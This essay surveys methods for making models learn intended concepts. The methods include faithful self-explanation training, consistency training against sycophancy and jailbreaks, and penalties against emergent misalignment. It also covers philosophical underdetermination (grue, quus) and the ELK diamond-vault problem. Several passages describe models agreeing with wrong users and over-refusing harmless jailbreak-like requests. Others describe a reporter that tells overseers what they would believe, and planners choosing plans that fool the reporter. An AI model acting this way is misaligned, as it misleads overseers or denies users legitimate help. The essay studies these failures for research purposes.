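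Training on rationales from people or other models can't be relied on to fix this, because those rationales describe their source's reasons rather than those of the model being trained. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that there is no fixed set of correct explanations, because an explanation's faithfulness depends on the particular model's decisions, which change during training. The fine-tuned models in that work also had trouble stating factors they had correctly identified as influential.

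Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, derived the training explanations from the model's own behaviour:

1. Ask the original model each question with and without a cue, such as a hint, and record both answers.
2. Turn the result into an explanation, for example that the answer would change from A to B if someone removed the hint.
3. Train the model to give this explanation when asked what would happen without the cue, while keeping its ordinary answers close to those of the original model.

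If e is the explanation and q the question about the cue, training minimises the average of

−log p(e | q) + λ KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x)).

KL measures how much the original model (p₀) and the current one (p) differ in the probabilities they assign to the answers.

Even with the second term, training changes some answers, making the recorded explanations for them false. In these cases, the trained model's explanation matched its current behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for a task about flattering the user and 63% for one about refusing requests. A model that had only memorised its training data would have kept giving the old explanations. Without the second term, explanations fitted the original model better than the current one.

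To test whether this extended to the model's internal computation, the researchers copied activations from one prompt to another, using pairs in which the hint affected the answer to only one prompt. They then measured how far the answer had moved towards the first prompt's answer, and how far the explanation had moved. Across layers and positions in the prompt, the two movements had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the second term. The model's answers and explanations therefore seem to depend on largely the same internal states.

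This training makes a model's reports more accurate without improving its reasons. A model that follows every hint could accurately report that it does. That would still help a designer, who could ask the model about its shortcuts and then correct them by other means. The explanations may stay accurate during the correction, because in further experiments, when other training changed the model's behaviour, its explanations changed along with it, without any new explanation labels.

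Other work in 2026 extends the idea beyond a single planted cue. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes training models on the results of many edits to ordinary prompts, after which they also became better at predicting the effect of hints. *Self-CTRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs instead of supplying them, to make the model's descriptions of itself agree with its behaviour. For example, a model that describes itself as refusing requests that involve discrimination should refuse them. Training could produce this agreement by changing either the description or the behaviour, so a designer who cares which one changes has to add another constraint. More generally, penalising a model for its stated reasons can change those reasons more than its behaviour.

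### The same answer with and without the user's opinion

In consistency training, the designer chooses a cue that should not matter and trains the model to respond as if the cue were absent. This requires no written reasons. A common target is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user even when the user is wrong.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared two ways of doing this. Each training example paired a clean prompt, which contained only a multiple-choice question, with a wrapped prompt, which added a remark such as "I like answer A", where A was wrong. As with data augmentation, the pair specifies an invariance, but the model's own response to the clean prompt replaces a human label.

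The output-level version, which Chua and colleagues introduced earlier, records the model's response to the clean prompt, then fine-tunes the model to write the same response to the wrapped prompt. The response has to come from the model itself. When the researchers used old responses from GPT-3.5 instead, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

The activation-level version ignores the response and compares what happens inside the network as it processes the prompt. It minimises the average over layers l and token positions t of

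‖hₗₜ(wrapped) − h⁰ₗₜ(clean)‖²,

where h is the list of activations at that point and h⁰ is the same list in the model before training. Training on every position proved unstable in early experiments, so the loss covers only the stretch of text at the end that the two prompts share. If the wrapped prompt is "I like answer A, but what do you think? What is 2 + 2?", the activations on "What is 2 + 2?" should be the same as if the first sentence were missing.

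Before training anything, the researchers tested whether matching activations could work. In a small model, Gemma 2 2B, they replaced the activations on the wrapped prompt with those from the clean one. This raised the share of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong answer from 49% to 86%. Replacing the activations in a single middle layer raised it only to 65%, so the user's opinion must influence the answer through several paths in the model.

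The table gives the training results in percent. The first three columns of figures show how often the model avoided the user's wrong answer, and the last three show its accuracy on MMLU questions without an opinion. The margins of error are about one point.

| Model | Avoids, before | Avoids, output-level | Avoids, activation-level | MMLU, before | MMLU, output-level | MMLU, activation-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
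| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |

Both versions worked about equally well on the Gemma models. On Gemini, which was the least sycophantic to begin with, only the output-level version made a clear difference.

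Output-level and activation-level training worked in different ways. As output-level training taught Gemma 3 4B to give matching responses to prompts with and without the opinion, its activations on the two prompts moved further apart. During activation-level training, the activations stayed close together, but the model became barely more likely to reproduce its exact response to the clean prompt. Output-level training therefore changed the behaviour without making the model process the question as if the opinion were absent. The model might instead have learned to detect the opinion and compensate for it, although the researchers did not establish this.

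The activation-level loss constrains the model's computation, but not the activations on the opinion text, which the model can still use while it writes its answer. Irpan and colleagues give this as one possible reason why overwriting the shared activations did not fully eliminate sycophancy. They had expected the internal constraint to be either too hard to train or much more effective, but it was neither.

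### Ignoring too much of the prompt

The two versions differed more on jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for instance as a role-play, to get the model to comply. The researchers trained on requests that the model refused when they were stated plainly but answered when they were disguised. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, output-level training reduced the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 67.8% to 2.9%, while activation-level training reduced it only to 52.2%.

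But output-level training made Gemini refuse harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks. The share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%, whereas activation-level training lowered it only to 95.2%. The correct response in every training example was a refusal, so a model could reduce the loss by treating the disguise as a reason to refuse. This rule fits the training pairs as well as ignoring the disguise does. The researchers expect that adding harmless requests with jailbreak-like wording to the training data, paired with answers, would correct the excess refusals.

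Consistency training can also carry over flaws in the response to the clean prompt. If a model answers wrongly without the user's opinion, the method trains it to answer wrongly when the opinion is included. If it answers a harmful request in plain form, the method can make it answer the disguised versions as well. Irpan and colleagues therefore kept only jailbreak pairs with a safe response to the plain request. A person also has to choose which cues the model should ignore, and the choice depends on context. A user's guess should not change the answer to an arithmetic question, but the answer should change if the user says the question contains a typing error.

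### Removing a concept during training

Sometimes the unwanted lesson is too broad to express as a cue in the prompt. Researchers have found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving wrong financial advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect they call emergent misalignment. The training data are consistent with both "give bad advice about money" and "be harmful in general", and do not show which rule the designer intends.

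Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes the broader rule harder to learn by removing chosen concepts from the model's activations during training. It assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction v in the space of activations. With v scaled to length 1, the method replaces the activations h with

h − (h·v)v.

If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), removing the component of h along v leaves (0, 4). Later layers receive nothing along v, so training cannot lower the loss by strengthening the concept there. This restricts what the model may use in its intermediate results, rather than in its input as a feature mask does. The designer still has to find a direction for the concept, and removing it also removes any legitimate information that lies along it.

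Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, leave the concepts in place and penalise the model only for strengthening them. They describe activations with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into tens of thousands of features, few of which are active at once. For a feature associated with misalignment, let z₀ be its activation in the original model and z its activation in the model during training. The penalty is

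max(0, z − z₀)².

If z₀ is 2 and z rises to 5, the penalty is 9. If z falls to 1, there is no penalty. For features that weaken as a model becomes misaligned, the penalty applies when z falls below z₀ instead. Training adds the average penalty, multiplied by a strength λ, to the ordinary loss.

A procedure chooses the features, in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model until it becomes misaligned, and find the features whose average activation on 44 test prompts has changed most.
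2. Strengthen each candidate in the original model to see whether it causes misalignment, then weaken it in the misaligned copy to see whether the misalignment decreases.
3. Rank the features that pass both tests by how much they can affect behaviour before the model's text becomes incoherent.

The second step matters because a feature can change during training without influencing behaviour. With this procedure, people don't have to name the concept, but they still have to write the prompts and define misalignment for the language models that judge the responses. The designer also has to produce the unwanted result once to learn how to prevent it.

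Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with six kinds of training data, including insecure code and bad financial, medical and legal advice. They trained on one kind at a time, using 5,900 examples. They selected the features with the financial data and used the same ones for all six kinds. The training task was to give bad advice, so the model had to keep the bad behaviour in one area without spreading it to others. With a strong penalty, misaligned responses to unrelated prompts fell by 93% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Incoherent responses rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the training task fell by 4.1%.

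This is stronger evidence of an effect on the computation than a change in written reasons would be, because the researchers had checked that the features influence behaviour. But the penalty covered only those features. When training continued for much longer, misalignment returned despite the penalty, and the evidence suggests that other features or layers had taken over the same role. The training data had not changed, so the model could still learn the broader rule in any way the penalty did not cover.

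### Cheaper remedies and entangled directions

Blocking features may often be unnecessary. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Models usually learned the training task before they became misaligned, and stopping training between the two avoided the misalignment in most cases while keeping more than 90% of task performance. Early stopping doesn't require identifying a concept, although someone has to monitor the model's behaviour on unrelated prompts during training.

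A direction named for one trait can also affect other behaviour. Preventative steering adds the direction for an unwanted trait to the activations during training, so that training shifts the weights less toward that trait. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), fine-tuning on data that displayed a trait raised its frequency from 4–34% to 89–100%, and preventative steering suppressed it only partly. The steering also changed how the models handled harmful requests, which suggests that the trait directions overlap with those for refusal. The change made the models safer in most cases, but not when a Llama model was steered against sycophancy. Each result comes from a single run.

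*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a way to find candidate directions without labels or a misaligned copy, by analysing how fine-tuning changed the model's weights. It proves that this recovers the direction of a spurious feature under certain assumptions, including that the feature's correlation with the task is not a natural one. If that assumption fails, the guarantee no longer holds. Someone can still inspect the most prominent directions and decide which to remove, but this takes knowledge of the task, because the weights don't show what the designer meant the model to learn.

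## Whether stated reasons can fix the intended concept

Every method so far supplements the labels with some statement about reasons, and models have repeatedly satisfied that statement in training while following a different rule. Better annotations and stronger penalties would prevent some of these failures, but an older philosophical argument implies that they cannot prevent all of them, because more than one concept fits any finite set of examples and stated reasons.

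### Green and grue

Goodman (1954), in *The New Riddle of Induction*, supposes that every emerald examined before some time t has been green, which supports the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. He then defines "grue" to apply to things examined before t if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is also grue, so the same observations fit "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But that hypothesis predicts that the emeralds examined later will be blue.

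Goodman argues that we cannot reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time. He introduces a companion word, "bleen", which applies to emeralds examined before t if they are blue and to other emeralds if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention a time to define "green" and "blue".

| Word to define | Examined before t | Other emeralds |
|---|---|---|
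| Grue, starting from our words | green | blue |
| Bleen, starting from our words | blue | green |
| Green, starting from the new words | grue | bleen |
| Blue, starting from the new words | bleen | grue |

Giving a reason for the prediction doesn't help either. We expect the next piece of copper to conduct electricity because samples of one material are usually alike in conductivity. Iron is an instance of that generalisation, but also of a stranger one, that things are alike in conductivity if they are all of one material or all on one desk. The stranger one implies that if one thing on Goodman's desk conducts, everything on it does. We can use the first generalisation as a reason only if we already know that it is the right kind, which is the problem we started with.

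Now suppose a designer adds a reason to the photographs of cows and camels, namely that the animal's shape should decide the answer. A rival rule uses the shape in photographs taken before t and the colour of the ground in later ones. If training ends at t, the rival rule fits every training label. It also passes every check that the ground makes no difference, because those checks all use photographs taken before t.

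A designer who lists harmless transformations instead of relevant features still has to know which features are relevant. Lopez-Paz quotes the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who holds that isolating the relevant features of a problem is equivalent to defining the transformations that leave it essentially the same.

Nobody uses "grue" in practice, and Goodman concedes that we get along well enough without a theory that excludes it. He considers such words extreme cases of a common problem, which is that past regularities are everywhere but only some are a good basis for prediction. "Cows stand on green ground" is an ordinary example of this problem.

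The argument shows that observations favour one prediction over another only if something already favours some categories over others. It doesn't show that green and grue are equally good, and Goodman never doubted that green was the right choice. In his own summary, a category becomes right by being adopted in the practice of making predictions, which he calls entrenchment (Goodman, 1984). A newly initialised network has no such practice, so its architecture and training procedure are what favour some categories over others.

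### Adding and quadding

The philosopher Saul Kripke found a similar problem in the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. In his example, someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 has to work out 68 + 57. The answer should be 125, but a sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant another function, "quus", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Kripke points out, in a passage reproduced in Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, that the person's past examples were finite in number and cannot settle which function the person meant.

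The person could cite a rule: to add two numbers, combine two heaps of those sizes and count the result. The sceptic can reply that "count" may have meant counting in the usual way unless one of the heaps had 57 or more items, in which case the answer is 5. If the person then gave a rule for counting, the sceptic could reinterpret its words too.

Verheggen's *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40* reports that most commentators have rejected this as a reading of Wittgenstein, but the puzzle doesn't depend on whether he meant it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*, Kripke responds by appealing to a community. We judge that someone means green by "green" if their use of the word agrees with ours. For a model, this would mean continuing to compare its answers with people's and correcting it, and the concept would never be settled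 for good.

Machine learning has a close counterpart to quus. Lopez-Paz describes a transformer that learns to add three-digit binary numbers perfectly but may fail on four-digit ones. There are 8 × 8 = 64 pairs of three-digit numbers, and moving to four digits adds 192 more. If each answer is a five-digit binary number, there are 32¹⁹² (or 2⁹⁶⁰) ways to answer the new pairs. All of them are consistent with perfect answers on the training pairs, but only one is addition.

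We can run the network on any of the 192 pairs, whereas a person asked to add huge numbers might give up, as Lewis (1983) remarks in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*. What the network computes is a matter of fact. The sceptic instead asks whether anything the designer said or wrote picks out addition as the standard for judging the network.

Neither puzzle arises if the possible inputs form a short, closed list. In the camel example with three yes-or-no features, three labels and one statement left two possible rules, and another label would have eliminated one of them. Statements can fix a function over inputs that somebody has already described in agreed terms, but they can't also fix those terms.

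### What a penalty measures

Even if everyone agrees on what the designer meant, training has to enforce it. Most of the methods in the earlier sections minimise something of the form

(1/n) Σᵢ [ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λM(f, xᵢ)],

where M is a measurement of the model's reasons at the training input xᵢ. It could be the squared gradient on masked pixels, the distance between attention and highlights, or the difference between the outputs for xᵢ and for an altered copy. Any two models with the same outputs and the same measurements at these n inputs get the same score, whatever they do elsewhere.

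A gradient penalty only requires the two models to agree in a tiny neighbourhood of each training input, so the gradient on the coloured patches could be small even though the model relied on them heavily. More inputs would help with that failure, but not with the failure on two binary features, where opposite errors cancelled in the measurement.

A designer can rule out some reasons without relying on measurement. An invariance built into the network holds for every input, and a model that receives images with the colour removed can't use colour on any of them. The argument therefore supports only the claim that a low penalty on a finite sample doesn't by itself guarantee that the model has the intended reasons on other inputs.

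### A reporter that predicts what people believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case where the rival rule is an ordinary one. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a sequence of actions, and the system chooses actions whose forecast video looks good to people. Some actions would make the video look good by tampering with the camera. The predictor must in some sense represent the tampering to forecast that video correctly.

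The designers therefore train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on scenes simple enough for people to label with confidence. Two reporters fit these labels:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every position in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
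- The human simulator takes only the actions and the forecast video, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as the answer.

The translator and the simulator agree whenever people can tell what happened, but give different answers when a robber or the system itself makes the camera footage misleading. If the labels contain mistakes, training favours the simulator. With ten wrong labels among 1,000, a perfect translator disagrees with those ten, while the simulator matches all 1,000.

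Better labels help only up to a point. The vault's operator could label the scenes, since they know which of a hundred software flaws they exploited and an observer might not think of that one. But a reporter could simulate an observer who checks for all hundred. AI assistants could teach people more, but the reporter could then simulate the better-informed people. A gap remains wherever the predictor has learned something that people and their assistants have not.

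Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for penalties that would make the simulator score worse even when its answers are the same. They tested each proposal by trying to construct a case where it fails.

A penalty on complexity favours the translator only if the translator is simpler than the simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human thinking, but the size of that model is fixed, while the translation gets longer as the predictor's concepts get further from ours. Translating from atoms to people may take a longer description than simulating a person does.

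Penalising computation time has the same difficulty, though it is less decisive here. The simulator has to reconstruct the scene from the video, while the translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. If questions are hard enough to answer from the video, the simulator might be too slow. Christiano and colleagues leave this as an open research direction.

Another proposal penalises the reporter for using quantities that the predictor computes late. The simulator needs the forecast video, which the predictor computes last, after the diamond's location. The counterexample is a careful robber who first makes the camera permanently show a safe diamond, and later steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the predictor has computed the tampering, its results determine what people will believe before they determine whether the theft will happen. A reporter that stops at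 the first sufficient clue then answers "safe".

The next penalty targets reporters that work with many predictors. A translator works with one particular predictor and produces nonsense with any other, whereas a simulator needs only the video, so it works with many. But a reporter could evade the penalty by storing a description of its own predictor and outputting nonsense when attached to a different one. The description takes little space if the predictor is large but simple to describe, like a huge number of atoms that all obey the same few laws.

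People could also compare the reporter's answers across scenes. If two scenes are nearly identical and the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where a person could see it, that is suspicious. The counterexample is a reporter that learns to pass whatever consistency checks people can apply. Christiano and colleagues say their argument for this counterexample is far from watertight.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a later proposal that rewards reporters whose answers vary more or respond more to changes in the predictor's state. A simulator can earn this reward by using that state as a source of randomness to choose among the stories that fit the video.

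These are counterexamples in the mathematical sense, so one coherent scenario is enough to reject a proposal, however unlikely it is. They show that none of the penalties guarantees a truthful reporter, but they do not establish which reporter ordinary training would find. In 2021, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that some method works in every case.

Guo and colleagues' work on self-explanation avoids the problem for one kind of question by taking the correct explanations from the model's own behaviour instead of a person's judgement. A reporter that repeated what people expected would be penalised whenever people were wrong. This method can't provide labels about a hidden diamond, because running the model again doesn't reveal where the diamond is.

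### Properties that are easier to mean

Lewis accepts that no further stipulation can answer the sceptic about meaning, because any stipulation is more language that can be reinterpreted in the same way. He concludes that the extra constraint lies in the world. Some properties are more natural than others, in that the things that share them really resemble one another, and natural properties are more eligible to be what somebody means. Adding is the same procedure for large numbers as for small ones, whereas quadding is one procedure or another depending on the size of the numbers. So with nothing else to decide between them, a person who says "plus" means addition.

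Eligibility comes in degrees, and other evidence can outweigh it. A person can mean quaddition by deciding to, as Lewis does when he writes about it, but this takes special effort.

If Lewis is right, there is a fact about which concept the designer intended, even though the examples are finite. But for a learner to find that concept, its inductive bias would also have to favour natural properties, and a general preference for simple rules does not ensure this. Lewis points out that any theory, however complicated, can be made simple by inventing a predicate F that applies to everything if the theory is true and to nothing otherwise. The whole theory is then the short sentence "everything is F". Simplicity therefore depends on the vocabulary, so Lewis requires the basic words to refer to perfectly natural properties. Complexity penalties also depend on the vocabulary, as do the description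 lengths that Marty and colleagues used to predict when networks switch rules.

The concept a designer wants may also be less natural than its rivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* pairs more natural properties with less natural ones, such as green with grue and addition with quaddition. It also ranks being composed entirely of carbon dioxide molecules as more natural than being a cappuccino, but someone building a drinks classifier wants it to detect cappuccinos. The shortcuts in the earlier sections, such as the colour of the ground or a patch beside a lesion, are not strange in the way grue is, and some are probably more natural than the intended concept. "What a person would believe" isn't gerrymandered either. So Lewis's reply deals with the sceptic's invented rivals but not with these more common ones.

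Philosophers also dispute the view itself. Williams, in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, argues that it has implausible commitments and considers several variants. One problem is that Lewis looks to physics for the perfectly natural properties, and everyday concepts such as "cow" are very far from physics.

### Whether models already have the concept

An empirical reply is that networks trained on enough data about the world learn concepts much like people's. If so, the labels and stated reasons only need to pick out a concept the model already has.

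A learner would need much less information if it only had to pick out the intended concept from those a model already represents. Suppose the model represents 65,536 concepts, including the intended one, and each label rules out half of those remaining. Sixteen labels are then enough, because 2¹⁶ = 65,536, whereas a learner with no preference among rules needs a label for every possible input.

The features that Ustaomeroglu and Qu selected with financial data also limited misalignment from other kinds of training data, as one would expect if the model had a general representation of harmful behaviour. But misalignment returned after longer training, which suggests that the model could also represent harmful behaviour in other ways. The experiment did not compare the model's concepts with people's.

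Agreement among networks is weak evidence for the reply, since the ordinary networks that Teney and colleagues trained on four-part images all converged on the easiest cue. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2021 that researchers could recognise some of the computations inside language models but could not recognise many others. They thought the models might use mostly human concepts, but also that some of the models' thinking might be alien and become more so as the models improved.

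The human simulator is a further difficulty, because a model that understands people well has both the concept of a diamond being in the room and the concept of people believing that it is. If both are among the 65,536 and they agree on every scene that people can label, no number of such labels will separate them. Convergence would make the intended concept available to training but would not ensure that training selects it.

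Researchers could test the two steps separately. To test availability, they could build simulated scenes in which they know the truth but the camera is misleading, and check whether a simple readout of the predictor's state, fitted only on scenes where the camera is accurate, still finds the diamond. To test selection, they could train reporters on scenes where truth and appearance agree, then test them on scenes where the two differ. The results would support the reply if larger models reported the truth more often, or needed fewer misleading scenes in training to do so. They would weaken it if larger models became better at predicting what people believe and reported that instead.

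### Ruling out the alternatives that matter

A designer with a limited task doesn't need a complete answer. If two rules agree on every input that will come up, it makes no practical difference which one the model has learned. For example, a calculator that quadds only when the numbers exceed 10¹⁰⁰ works fine for household accounts. The designer has to exclude only the rival rules that differ from the intended one within the range of use, and for many products a short list of known shortcuts may cover most of them.

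Christiano and colleagues describe a view of this kind among people who are optimistic about AI safety. These optimists think developers can limit themselves to weaker systems, on tasks they can break into parts that people understand, and use those systems to help find a more lasting solution. This requires much less than a guarantee for every possible model, but developers would have to keep their uses within the range that somebody has checked.

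One can measure whether a model trained with stated reasons applies the intended concept correctly in actual use. If it makes no errors on 3,000 cases drawn at random from that use, its error rate on such cases is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. This calculation doesn't depend on any view about Goodman's grue problem. But the figure is valid only while new cases arise in the same way as the sample, so a change of hospital or a new camera model requires a new sample.

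Systems that search for good outcomes break this condition by searching. Suppose the vault's planner considers a million plans, and one in 100,000 would fool the reporter. A random check of 3,000 plans would miss the problem 97% of the time. But about ten of the million plans would fool the reporter, and the planner may well choose one of them, because a plan that only has to look good is often easier to find than one that protects the diamond. The check should therefore sample the plans that the planner chooses, and the people doing it need a way to locate the diamond without relying on the camera.
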